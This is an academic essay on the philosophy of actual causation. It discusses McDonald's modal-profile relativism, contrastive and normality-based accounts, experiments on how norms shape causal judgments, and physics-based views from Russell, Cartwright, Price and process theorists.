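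The profile must hold fixed slightly more than the lock and the layout. These stop the Prince from both watering the plant and eating the biscuits, but he could have done neither, for instance by taking a nap. This makes little difference in the case of the plant. If we add "takes a nap" as a third value, his eating biscuits still counts as a cause, because Halpern's definition needs only one alternative on which the plant thrives. But if he could have napped, it is no longer true that he would have had a stomachache whenever he didn't water the plant. To get that result, we must also hold fixed that he either watered the plant or ate the biscuits.

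Realists could respond that the troublesome profiles are inapt, but the condition that models represent only serious possibilities doesn't show this, because these profiles go wrong by leaving possibilities out, such as a crimson chip or a Prince who waters the plant and eats biscuits too. Requiring an apt model to represent all the serious possibilities would exclude these profiles, but realists would still have to say what makes a possibility serious. McDonald thinks that some version of the problem also arises under Hall's rule.

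### Causation as a three-place relation

McDonald's remedy is to treat causation as a relation between a cause, an effect and a modal profile. Given that the factory makes only scarlet and cyan chips, the chip's being red caused Alice to peck, but given that the chip could have been crimson, it didn't. On her view, both claims are true, and there is no further, unqualified fact about whether its being red caused the peck.

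Ordinary causal claims leave the profile unstated, which would explain why we have conflicting intuitions about the Prince's biscuits. The profile also determines what a negative description covers. If we hold the factory fixed, "not red" covers only cyan, but otherwise it covers every colour except red.

In her account of her dissertation, McDonald compares the relativity of causation to the relativity of simultaneity. In special relativity, two distant events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another. Neither frame is more correct than the other, and which events are simultaneous in a given frame doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

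She also explains why some profiles seem more natural than others. People tend to prefer causal relations that hold in many situations, because they can rely on them without tracking unusual background conditions. For example, someone who believed that eating biscuits makes plants wilt would be mistaken in any palace with a different lock. This is a practical reason to attend to some profiles over others, and McDonald treats the influence of norms on causal judgment the same way. She thinks realists can accept such reasons, because they affect which causal structure we attend to without changing the structures themselves.

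### Whether one complete model would end the relativity

McDonald gives two answers to the objection that the relativity comes from using small models. According to this objection, a complete model, representing every way things could have gone, would be accurate even if no profile were specified.

Her first answer relies on a device that Hausman, Stern and Weinberger, in *Systems without a Graphical Causal Representation*, call "the elusive cylinder". A water bath keeps a cylinder of gas at a constant temperature. A piston with a weight on it closes the top. The piston can be locked in one of three positions or left free to move. The gas obeys the ideal gas law, so its pressure times its volume is proportional to its temperature.

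| | Piston locked | Piston free |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the temperature | The water bath | The water bath |
| What determines the volume | The position of the lock | Temperature and pressure |
| What determines the pressure | Temperature and volume | The weight |

Suppose pressure times volume is 12 in convenient units. If the piston is free and the weight produces a pressure of 2, the volume is 6. Doubling the weight raises the pressure to 4, which reduces the volume to 3. If the piston is locked at a volume of 6, the pressure is again 2, but doubling the weight has no effect. Raising the pressure to 4 requires locking the piston at a volume of 3 or heating the gas. So locking the piston makes volume determine pressure, rather than the other way around.

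Hausman and colleagues contrast the cylinder with a light switch that works only when the house has power. The power affects whether the switch makes a difference, but it never makes the light control the switch. In the cylinder, the arrow between pressure and volume changes direction, so no single graph without loops fits both settings. Drawing arrows in both directions doesn't help, because the graph doesn't show which arrows are active. They also consider treating the locked and free cylinders as two systems, each with its own graph, but then neither graph represents what happens when someone unlocks the piston.

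McDonald concludes that no single model can be complete, but the cylinder case rules out only a complete model of the usual kind. We could write one pair of equations with a condition in each. If the piston is locked, the lock determines the volume, and the pressure is 12 divided by the volume. If it is free, the weight determines the pressure, and the volume is 12 divided by the pressure. These equations correctly predict what happens when someone locks or frees the piston. But pressure and volume each appear in the other's equation, and McDonald, like most writers on actual causation, considers only models without such loops. Hausman and colleagues themselves allow that some other form of representation might work. Someone who wants a complete model would have to find another kind and define actual causation for it.

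McDonald's second answer is that even if a complete representation exists, it would make nearly every event a direct cause of nearly everything later. For example, suppose a car was parked in the suburbs of Seattle on 21 May 1932. According to McDonald, our best physical theories allow that the car could instead have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan in December 2019 and exploded in time to kill the first COVID-19 patient before the virus spread, which would have prevented the pandemic. A complete model must include this alternative, so the car's being parked where it was is a direct cause of the pandemic.

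A defender of the complete model could question whether the car is a direct cause. The alternative in which the car goes to Wuhan and explodes combines decades of events into one value of one variable. If the variable described only the car's state on that day in 1932, its influence would pass through later variables, and the car would be at most an indirect cause. McDonald finds this result less troubling, and so might a realist who wants, as Lewis did, a broad notion of causation that doesn't select causes by our interests.

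The same problem arises without wormholes. Billy has perfect aim, so instead of throwing at the bottle he could have knocked Suzy's rock out of the air, and the bottle would have survived. A complete model has to include this possibility, so Billy's throw at the bottle passes even the but-for test. Suzy's throw is also a cause in that model, so the model loses the distinction between the two throws that theories of actual causation were meant to explain. To restore the distinction, we have to leave out some possibilities, which means choosing a profile.

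Ismael, in *Causal Content and Global Laws*, opposes complete models for another reason. She thinks philosophers fixate on global models because they look at the products of science rather than its practice. In practice, experimenters use models of open subsystems, which can be influenced from outside. This supports McDonald's rejection of a complete model, but Ismael takes it to favour a more pragmatic account of possibility, whereas McDonald wants to remain a realist.

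### Contrasts and possibility horizons

Other philosophers had already added terms to the causal relation beyond cause and effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists a form in which c causes e rather than some alternative e\*, another, based on Hitchcock's work, in which c rather than c\* causes e, and a four-place form that combines them. Schaffer defends the four-place form, calling causation "a quaternary, contrastive relation" (quoted in Weber and De Bal) in which c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*, where C\* and E\* are non-empty sets of alternative events. Roughly, such a claim is true if the alternative effect would have occurred had the alternative cause occurred.

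This deals neatly with the case of the Prince. His eating biscuits rather than watering the plant caused it to wilt rather than thrive, but his eating biscuits rather than napping didn't, since the plant would have wilted anyway. Once we name the contrast, we don't need to mention the lock. But if somebody says only that the Prince ate biscuits rather than not eating any, we can't tell whether the plant would otherwise have thrived unless we know what he would have done instead. Schaffer relies on the conversation to supply a more specific contrast.

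Contrasts for the cause and the effect don't settle everything that a modal profile settles. In the lamp case, "the switch was up rather than down" and "the room was lit rather than dark" leave open whether both lamps could have been off. Schaffer is open to a version of his view, Total-Contrasts, that adds contrasts for other events, and McDonald thinks causal relativism is plausibly a demanding version of Total-Contrasts.

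*Causation and contrast classes*, by Robert Northcott, develops a similar four-place view but takes causation to be well defined only in "uniform" cases, in which either all or none of the alternatives to the cause stand in the right relation to the alternatives to the effect. So if the Prince's alternatives are watering the plant and taking a nap, there is apparently no answer to whether his eating the biscuits caused the plant's death, because only one of the alternatives saves the plant. On Halpern's definition, one such alternative was enough for causation. Restricting causation to uniform cases therefore blocks the argument that Billy's throw was a cause, but also leaves it unanswered whether his throw was a cause.

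Caroline Touborg's *The dual nature of causation* (2018) makes causation a three-place relation between a cause, an effect and a possibility horizon, a notion McDonald considers akin to her own. A genuine process must connect the cause to the effect, and the effect must depend on the cause within the horizon, in a sense Touborg calls security-dependence. Only the second condition involves the horizon. This limits the relativity, because a wider horizon can't make something a cause if no process connects it to the effect. Touborg uses the first condition to separate genuine causes from preempted backups, so the possibility of Billy's knocking Suzy's rock aside shouldn't make him a cause of the shattering. McDonald has no such condition, and on her view his throw does cause the shattering relative to a profile that includes that possibility. But Touborg's account then depends on whether we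 can say what a genuine process is without first choosing a description of the episode.

### The price of relativism

McDonald accepts that, on her view, causation is mind-independent but "what caused the plant to wilt?" has no unique answer until someone supplies a profile. She thinks this is no great loss, because the answer is determinate once we have a profile, and if we must choose between mind-independence and a unique answer, we should keep mind-independence. In a paper still under review, McDonald argues that the conditions on the counterfactuals that matter to causation can't at once yield a determinate answer, hold without being relative to anything, and be independent of minds and language.

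Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, had already attacked the idea that there is an objective fact about whether "the causal relation" holds between two events. He says he objects to "the", not to "objective". He thinks philosophers should describe the many ways in which events can be causally related instead of looking for one relation. Hitchcock accepts many kinds of causal relation, whereas McDonald accepts one kind with an extra place, but both deny that mind-independence requires a unique answer to whether one event caused another.

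A profile may not always be enough to yield a determinate answer. The two models of the rocks can both be accurate on the same profile but give different answers about Billy, because they include different events. McDonald needs her condition of Evident Mediation to exclude the smaller model, and that condition depends on which events are distinct. Choosing a profile settles this for the lamps but may not for the forest fire.

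### Whether the choice of profile does all the work

Pragmatists also think that once someone has chosen a model, the world settles the rest. If every dispute about causes requires somebody to choose a profile, and people choose the one that suits their purposes, then calling the remaining facts mind-independent seems to add little. Suzy's lawyer can point out that Billy could have knocked her rock aside. Relative to a profile that includes this possibility, Billy's throw did cause the bottle to break. McDonald has to agree, so she can't tell the court which profile to use.

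Opponents of contrastive accounts have made a similar complaint. According to the talk *Contrastive Causation* (2015), in all but the simplest cases, contrasts solve the puzzles about causation only if we can say which contrasts are admissible. The talk argues that the context of the causal claim determines which are admissible, and that the contrasts are redundant once we have taken the context into account. One could make the same argument about profiles.

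The complaint is less damaging to McDonald's view than it looks, because profiles aren't just models. Two models with different variables can share a profile, and if her other conditions work, the apt ones among them will agree. The Utrecht fish doorbell also shows that some choices of model depend on possibilities that engineers can check, such as whether the alert can fail by itself. But there are many profiles on which an event isn't a cause, and the relation itself includes no ranking of them. If a profile holds Suzy's throw fixed, for example, the throw has no alternative and can't be a cause of anything relative to that profile. The same goes for any other event, so no event is a cause relative to every profile. This makes the comparison with simultaneity imperfect, because some facts in special relativity are the same in all frames, such as the order of two events when a signal could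 have passed from one to the other.

A traditional realist will want to say that some profiles are privileged. Montminy and Russo (2015), in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, come close to this. They agree that causation is a matter of difference-making but hold that it is a two-place relation. On their view, the circumstances of the cause and effect determine which alternatives are relevant, regardless of who is talking. The complete absence of an event is always a relevant alternative, and so is anything between the event and its absence. If an assassin puts 10 mg of poison in a victim's coffee, the relevant alternatives include 9 mg, 8 mg and none.

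Montminy and Russo think that some supposed evidence for relativity just comes from adding details to the story. In Hitchcock's puzzle of the two assassins, Captain yells "fire!", Assistant fires, and Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. It isn't clear whether the yell caused Victim to survive. If a crowd was about to carry Victim out of range, it seems that it didn't, because Victim would have escaped anyway. If Captain could have given the order silently from a balcony, it seems that it did. They say the two versions differ in their facts, not merely in who is discussing them.

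Montminy and Russo make the same reply to Schaffer about a case in which a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger as he is about to set off a bomb with it. He uses his left forefinger instead, so the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion. Schaffer observes that the bite does cause it if the contrast is the dog's biting off the terrorist's head, as it was supposed to do. Montminy and Russo answer that the case is different if the dog might well have bitten off his head, and that this fact about the dog makes the bite a cause whatever anyone has in mind.

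This reply doesn't work as well for Alice. We can agree on every fact about her, the chip and the factory and still ask whether the chip could have been crimson. Montminy and Russo's account of relevance also includes norms, and they grant that relevance depends partly on human expectations. They avoid relativity to speakers by appealing to general human interests rather than those of the people in a particular conversation. Unlike McDonald's view, theirs therefore gives a unique answer except in borderline cases, but it gives up the full mind-independence that McDonald's keeps.

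McDonnell proposes a two-tier account, on which the truth of causal claims can vary with context but a mind-independent standard determines which events are causally connected. He calls the context that matters for the second tier the canonical context. A realist who accepts this account has to explain what makes that context canonical, other than our convenience. In Alice's case, the standard would have to settle whether the chip could have been crimson. The laws of physics allow this but the factory's machinery doesn't, and it is hard to see what mind-independent fact would make one of these the relevant constraint rather than the other.

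## Whether norms are part of causation or only of causal judgment

When people say what caused an event, they rarely state which alternatives they have in mind, but experiments suggest that norms influence which ones they consider. These norms can be statistical (what usually happens) or prescriptive (what ought to happen). If changing a rule, with everything else the same, can lead people to count something as a cause that they otherwise would not, a realist must either attribute the change to the people making the judgment or accept that causation itself depends partly on what people expect and forbid.

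### The professor and the pens

The best-known experiment is in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. Both groups take them, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders about the rule. One Monday Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

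Participants rated their agreement with the claims that Professor Smith caused the problem and that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, report average ratings of 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. They say that each participant rated only one claim, whereas McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, describes participants as rating both. The result is puzzling on either design, because the two acts contributed in the same way. The receptionist would have had a pen if either person had left one on the desk.

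Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7. Halpern and Hitchcock report the averages as 4.05 for Professor Smith and 2.51 for the assistant, so the average participant was neutral about whether Smith caused the problem. Converted to that scale, the original averages are 6.2 and 2.8, so the gap shrank from 3.4 points to about 1.5. When the story let professors take pens too, Smith's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant's action and the rule for assistants were the same in both versions, so people seem to judge one candidate cause partly by comparison with the other.

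In other experiments, the two kinds of norm conflict. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a version by Roxborough and Cumby in which professors always took pens and assistants never did, although the rule still favoured assistants. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't, so the rule outweighed the habit. In another experiment, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong asked about abortion and euthanasia, and people with opposing moral views disagreed about what the person who performed the act had caused. This is awkward for a realist who takes ordinary judgments at face value, because two people could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about its causes.

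### Ranking possibilities by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock build this sensitivity into the definition of actual causation. They start from the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition and add a ranking of worlds by normality. A world assigns a value to each variable in the model, and the ranking can reflect any of the norms that they allow for default values. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern had put all worlds on a single scale. To avoid counting a needless antidote as a cause of survival, he had to say that adding it is more normal than poisoning unprotected coffee. The later version does not have to rank every pair of worlds, so it can leave these two incomparable.

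To show that an event was a cause, we need a world in which neither the event nor the effect happens. Halpern and Hitchcock call such a world a witness and count it only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. They also grade causes. The more normal an event's best witness is compared with those of other candidates, the more willing people should be to call the event a cause.

In the pen case, let PT be 1 if the professor takes a pen, AT be 1 if the assistant takes one, and PO be 1 if the problem occurs. The equation is PO = min(PT, AT), since the problem occurs only if both take pens.

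| PT | AT | PO | Role in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | What happened |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Witness for the professor's act |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Witness for the assistant's act |

The professor obeys the rule in the second row and breaks it in the third, so the second row is more normal and the professor's act is the better cause. Whether the assistant's act is a cause at all depends on how normal it is for an assistant to leave the pens alone. If that is as normal as taking one, the third row is as normal as what happened, and the act is a cause, though a worse one. But the story says that assistants typically take pens. If leaving them alone is therefore less normal, the third row is less normal than what happened, and the assistant's act is not a cause. When professors are also allowed to take pens, the two witnesses are about equally normal, which fits the replication.

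Grading also helps with long chains of events. In *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, a lit match ignited a cask of rum aboard a ship. The ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a lot of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and the court held that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, the death depends on the match only if there is rum, other flammable material, a Lloyd's policy and an unstable executive, all of which they treat as atypical. The witness for the match must include all four, while the witness for the financial loss must include only one of them, the unstable executive. The witness for the loss is therefore more normal, which makes the loss a better cause of the death than the match is.

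People can accept the same equations and still disagree about causes, as in the case of the gardener who didn't water the plants. If we always rank inaction as more normal than action, his omission isn't a cause, because its witness, a world in which he waters the plants, is less normal than what happened. If we rank watering and not watering as equally normal, his omission is a cause, but so is the Queen's. If we think his job makes watering normal for him, only his omission is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock present this flexibility as an advantage, but it means their definition doesn't favour any of these views. We have to find the ranking some other way, which in Roxborough and Cumby's story means deciding whether the rule or the habit prevails. We can't use a norm like "don't cause problems", because we would need to know who caused the problem before we could apply it.

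Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the complaint that their definition makes actual causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that it does, but reply that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity". In their view, the equations remain objective, and actual causation is a specialised notion that people use to assign responsibility after the event. Lewis thought that the causes of an event are objective, and that our interests affect only which of them we pick out as "the" cause. For Halpern and Hitchcock, actual causation itself depends on our interests.

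### When either act would have been enough

In the pen case, the problem required both acts. Icard and colleagues also tested stories in which one act was enough. In one version of a story, a motion detector goes off only when Billy and Suzy are both in a room, and in another, one person is enough to set it off. Suzy always acts as she should, while Billy breaks a rule in half the versions. Each of 480 people recruited online read one version of one of four stories and rated from 1 to 7 whether Billy caused the outcome. The researchers excluded those who misremembered the story, which left 426. A second experiment used unusual events instead of forbidden ones, and 370 of 480 participants remained after the same check.

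| Average rating of the event as a cause | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Not forbidden | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Not unusual | 4.58 | 4.67 |

Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating by 2.2 points when the outcome needed both people, but lowered it by 0.9 when either was enough. Unusual events also raised ratings in the first case, by 1.0, and lowered them in the second, by 0.8.

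Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking doesn't by itself predict the fall in Billy's rating. If either person is enough, Billy's absence makes a difference only if Suzy is absent too, and vice versa. The only witness for both is therefore the world in which the room is empty. A rule against Billy's being there makes that world more normal, which gives no reason to rate him lower. Icard and colleagues leave open whether an extension of the framework could explain the result.

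### Why norms change people's answers

Some explanations appeal to blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they think badly of that person. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann suggest that the effect depends on how people understand the question, which they may take to be about who is accountable. These explanations fit the original pen experiment well, since Smith broke the rule.

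They have more trouble with the stories in which either person is enough. Icard and colleagues argue that if people were reporting blame, breaking a rule should have raised Billy's rating there too, or at least not lowered it. Blame is also a poor explanation where nobody has done anything wrong. Icard and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than some number. Alex gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. But blame may still play some part. In the first experiment's only story with a good outcome, where the characters start a car, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit wrongdoers with good results.

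Blanchard and Schaffer, among others, hold that norms affect which alternatives people treat as relevant. When researchers ask people how things might have gone differently, they tend to mention alternatives that are common or good. Icard and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Suppose that an event C and another event A both happened, and let P(C) be how readily people imagine C happening. They assume that P(C) is higher if C is common or permitted. The strength of C as a cause is

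(1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

Necessity is whether the effect would not have happened without C, given that A happened. Sufficiency is how likely C is to bring about the effect when A may or may not happen. If the effect needs both events, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is P(A), so the strength is 1 − P(C)(1 − P(A)). If either event is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is P(C).

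Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 0.2 for an act that breaks a rule and 0.8 for one that doesn't. In the pen case, the professor's strength as a cause is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the assistant's is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the rule lets both take pens, each has a strength of 0.84, so the professor's strength falls and the assistant's rises, as in the replication. If one missing pen had been enough to cause the problem, the professor's strength would be 0.2, which matches the reversal that Icard and colleagues found.

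The formula also implies that breaking a rule should matter more when the other person breaks one too. With the same numbers, breaking a rule adds 0.12 to a person's strength if the other person obeys the rules and 0.48 if not. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (2022) tested for this kind of interaction, using moral norms with 1,000 people and norms of proper functioning with 3,000, and found robust evidence for it. An earlier paper, *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, supported two further predictions of the model in a test with 1,008 participants.

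These results are better evidence for the formula than for the idea that inspired it, that people imagine alternatives at random. Icard and colleagues did not test that idea directly, and they note that the formula would work equally well with some other measure of normality in place of P. They also apply the formula only to simple cases with two causes. To extend it to Suzy's and Billy's rocks, they would have to say which variables to hold fixed, and theories of actual causation already disagree about that.

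### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Different wording could help to separate judgments of causation from judgments of accountability. In most of these experiments the claim names a person, and "Professor Smith caused the problem" can easily mean that Smith is answerable for it. Researchers could instead ask whether Smith's taking a pen caused the desk to run out, and ask separately who was accountable. If participants then gave the same causal answers for Smith and the assistant, that would support Samland and Waldmann's explanation. McDonald notes that many later studies have avoided loaded phrases such as "the problem" and still found an effect of norms. Norms of proper functioning also affect causal judgments, which counts against a pure blame account, although people might blame whoever designed or maintained a faulty machine.

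Another test uses rules unrelated to the outcome. Suppose Smith takes a pen while wearing a tie that the department has banned. If the tie raises Smith's rating as a cause, people are probably reacting to Smith rather than to the act. Some experimenters have reported that even violations of silly rules raise such ratings, which suggests bias. But if the silly rule forbids the act itself, the act becomes abnormal, so the formula also predicts a rise. The test is informative only when the violation leaves the relevant act as normal as before.

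Researchers could ask people to imagine the assistant not taking the pen, without mentioning any rule. If the assistant's rating as a cause then rose towards the professor's, this would be direct evidence that norms affect causal judgments by changing which alternatives people consider.

### From judgments to causation

None of these results shows by itself that causation depends on norms. Participants can know what would have happened if either pen had not been taken and still rate the two acts differently. To conclude that causation depends on norms, one must also assume that a theory of causation should agree with people's considered judgments about cases. McDonald accepts that assumption but points out that people also think causation would exist even if humans had never evolved. A theory on which norms help determine causes fits people's judgments about the cases but conflicts with this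 belief.

McDonald thinks her own view satisfies both, since it says norms only guide which modal profile people choose. In the pen case, people consider a possibility in which the professor obeys the rule and the assistant still takes a pen. The problem doesn't arise there, so the professor's act is a cause. The assistant broke no rule, so people don't consider an alternative to the assistant's act. If they do, McDonald suggests, they keep the professor's behaviour normal and ask whether the assistant then makes a difference. The receptionist has a pen either way, so they judge that the assistant isn't a cause. Relative to another profile, in which the professor takes a pen and the assistant may or may not take one, the assistant's act is a cause too.

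McDonald says that her view is compatible with various psychological explanations, including the formula of Icard and colleagues. So the experiments can't distinguish between her view and Halpern and Hitchcock's. Both can predict the same ratings, because they combine objective dependence with a selection guided by norms. Both views also face a similar difficulty with the study on abortion and euthanasia. If the participants had different profiles or rankings in mind, their answers could all be correct, yet they would presumably think they disagreed with each other.

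A realist who uses the existential rule would say that both acts caused the problem and that participants who denied that the assistant's act was a cause were mistaken. But such realists also test their theories against people's judgments about Suzy and Billy, so they need a reason to trust those judgments and not the ones about the pens. One reason is that the pen judgments change when only the rule about taking pens changes, and we have plausible psychological explanations of why. Nobody has offered a similar explanation of why people deny that Billy broke the bottle. This defence would weaken if norms were found to affect that judgment too.

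Norms also affect judgments about much besides causation. People tend to say that agents who broke a rule acted more freely and more intentionally, and even that they were less happy. *The Impact of Ignorance Beyond Causation* reports one large experiment that replicated and extended twelve of the original studies. We would not ordinarily conclude from the happiness judgments that people who break rules are less happy, and a realist can likewise hold that norms affect causal judgments without affecting causation. But Halpern and Hitchcock could answer that causation differs from happiness, because the concept of a cause serves partly to assign responsibility, and norms are clearly relevant to that.

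Hitchcock and Knobe defend this claim about the concept's purpose by arguing that judgments of actual causation help us find suitable targets for corrective action. In the pen case, it makes more sense to stop professors from taking pens than to stop the assistants, for whom the pens were intended. McDonald replies that we may have acquired the concept without its having served such a purpose. Infants learn about causes partly from single episodes, by noticing that one object touches another just before the second moves. In Albert Michotte's experiments of the 1940s, people saw one object "launch" another in this way, but not if there was a large enough gap or delay between them. Norms apply only to types of situation, so a child could learn from such cues without any norms. McDonald therefore proposes that our first concept of causation is free of norms, and that the adult concept refers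 to the same relation even if norms now influence how we identify it.

She grants that the norm-laden relation also exists, so the remaining dispute is over which relation should be called "actual causation". The developmental evidence supports her answer better for some kinds of cause than for others. A child who has learned to recognise collisions has not yet learned that failing to water a plant can kill it, and norms seem to matter most for omissions like this. Contact and timing also don't guarantee a cause. Michotte's successors usually show their objects on a screen, where a program moves both shapes and the first doesn't push the second.

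## Whether physics supplies causes that no model has to choose

In a real collision, unlike in Michotte's displays, one ball does push another, regardless of what anyone expects or forbids. A realist might hope to find causes by tracing physical influences from one thing to the next, without choosing variables, possibilities or norms. If this worked for rocks and bottles, the court could ignore both lawyers' models.

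Bertrand Russell (1912) argued in *On the Notion of Cause* that physics contains no causes. He pointed out that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy, and he wanted philosophers to give it up too.

### What determines an event

Russell attacked the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. The principle is useful only if causes recur, so we must describe them loosely. Putting a penny into a ticket machine can happen many times, provided we don't specify the penny's temperature. But an earthquake could wreck the machine before the ticket comes out. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. We would then be describing the machine's whole surroundings, which will almost certainly never be the same again.

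Russell argues that physics doesn't use such causes. Given the positions and velocities of some gravitating bodies at one instant, we can calculate their positions at any other instant, but nothing in the calculation marks one body's state as the cause of another's. We can also run the calculation backwards, so the future determines the past just as the past determines the future. If we insist on using the word "cause", Russell says, the cause of an event is "two states of the whole universe".

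Relativity limits what can affect an event to part of the universe, because no influence travels faster than light. Suppose that Suzy's rock breaks the bottle one second after she throws it. Light travels about 300,000 km in a second, so only what lay within that distance of the bottle at the moment of the throw could affect the shattering. If the laws are deterministic, the complete state of this region, which is a cross-section of the event's past, determines that the bottle shatters, but the state of a smaller part doesn't. If we leave out a patch of space 200,000 km away, for instance, we haven't ruled out a powerful laser there that would destroy the rock in flight. Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the emptiness of that patch are all parts of what determines the shattering, and the laws don't pick out one of them as its cause.

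Hartry Field's *Causation in a physical world* (2003) starts from Russell's claim that the laws of physics are incompatible with causation as we normally understand it, and don't merely leave causes out. The cross-section helps to explain why, because we normally think of a cause as one or a few local events, and these are never enough to determine anything.

A realist could reply that the distant patch of space is irrelevant, since small changes there would have made no difference to the bottle, while a small change in Suzy's aim would have. Russell's term for this is practical isolation. A system is practically isolated if no outside conditions occur that would upset it by more than some margin of error. He thinks that when we say A causes B, we are describing the simplest sort of practically isolated system. But a system is isolated only in some respects. The Earth, he says, is isolated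 for falling bodies but not for tides. So we have to choose a respect and a margin of error before we can use the laws to determine whether Suzy, her rock and the bottle form an isolated system. If we also consider what would have happened with a laser in the distant patch, the patch's being empty made a difference to the bottle. This is the relativity McDonald describes, and her modal profiles seem to fit Russell's physics well.

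Some philosophers reject the premise that physics has no causes. In *Causation in Physics*, Weaver (2025) argues from the successes of experimental physics that some of our best physical theories can't do without them. Experimenters need causal knowledge to build and run their equipment, but it's less clear whether the theories they test must therefore include causes, since Russell could reply that an experiment is just a system someone has carefully isolated.

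### Strategies that work

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agrees with Russell that we can't derive causal claims from laws of association, which state how often things occur together. But she argues that we can't do without causal claims. She begins with a letter from TIAA, which sold life insurance to college teachers. TIAA policyholders lived longer on average than people insured by commercial companies, but the letter admitted that buying a policy wouldn't make her live longer. She also describes how French canal builders found that spraying oil on swamps helped control malaria and that burying contaminated blankets didn't. This was true whatever they believed or wanted.

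Laws of association don't distinguish effective strategies from useless ones. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease and exercise prevents it, and that 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers exercise. With invented rates of heart disease, we might find:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 4% | 2% |
| People who don't | 20% | 12% |
| Everyone | 5.6% | 11% |

Smokers as a whole have about half as much heart disease as non-smokers, although smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. To judge smoking as a strategy, we have to compare smokers and non-smokers with the same exercise habits. But we shouldn't divide people by an irrelevant factor, because that can also reverse the comparison. When Berkeley's graduate school was accused of discriminating against women, researchers found that the difference in admission rates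 disappeared within most of its 85 departments, because women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. This was a good defence because applying to a crowded department causes rejection. Cartwright remarks that nobody would accept the same defence if the difference had disappeared when applicants were grouped by how well they roller-skated.

Cartwright proposes that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where all other causes of E are held fixed. This doesn't define causation, because "causes" appears on both sides. She says that two worlds could have the same laws of association but different causal laws. She concludes that if it is objective which strategies work, it must also be objective which causal laws hold.

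Cartwright's argument supports realism about general causal claims, but not about actual causes. Throwing a rock is an effective way to break a bottle for both Suzy and Billy, so its effectiveness does not determine whose throw broke a particular bottle. Cartwright notes that several causal laws may apply to a single event, and that it is still legitimate to ask which factor brought it about on that occasion. Her argument does not settle that question.

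### Causes from an agent's point of view

Huw Price accepts that agents need causal concepts but explains this by facts about agents. In *Two Bits of Noûs From 1979*, Ismael and Price compare Cartwright's argument with one that John Perry also published in *Noûs* in 1979. Perry argued that agents need indexicals, words like "I", "here" and "now". For example, a woman lost in a city can't use a perfect map to get home until she can think "I am here". We explain her need for that thought by her position in the city, not by an extra feature, hereness, that the map left out. Similarly, our need for causal concepts might come from our position as agents, in which case it wouldn't show that causation is an extra feature of the world.

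In *Foreign Perspectives on the Causal Realm*, Price calls causal concepts perspectival, meaning that they depend on the standpoint of whoever uses them, specifically their standpoint as an agent who deliberates. Roughly, someone deciding what to do treats the past as settled and asks what will follow from each option, so she sees her influence as running from her choice to later events. Price thinks this explains better than rival accounts why causes come before effects. Differently placed creatures could apply the same concepts to different cases. If they deliberated in the opposite direction in time, they might describe as causes the events we describe as effects. In his more recent commentary, *The practical arrow*, Price argues that physics alone can't explain why we can't affect the past, and that we must also appeal to our orientation in time as agents.

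If causation depends on agents, we might worry that people with different abilities could make conflicting causal claims and all be right. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, replies that if all agents share the same perspective, causal claims don't vary arbitrarily. DeWitt argues that a pragmatist doesn't have to accept Price's view. On DeWitt's "pragmatist realism", human concerns help us identify causes, but whether one thing causes another doesn't depend on an agent's perspective.

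Price's view bears more on mind-independence than on whether there is a unique answer. It concerns the direction of causation, and Suzy's lawyer and Billy's lawyer agree about that, since both think throws come before breakages. They disagree about whether Billy's throw was a cause of the shattering, and a perspective that all humans share can't explain or settle that disagreement.

### Following the physical connection

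Process theories are the most direct attempt to find causes in physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they analyse causation in terms of processes and the transmission of something, such as energy. Wesley Salmon distinguished causal processes from other sequences by their capacity to carry a mark. A baseball scratched in flight still has the scratch when it lands. But if a rotating lamp sends a spot of light round the walls of a room, and we hold red glass against the wall at one point, the spot turns red there and is white again further on. The moving spot is therefore not a causal process, though the light travelling from the lamp to the wall is.

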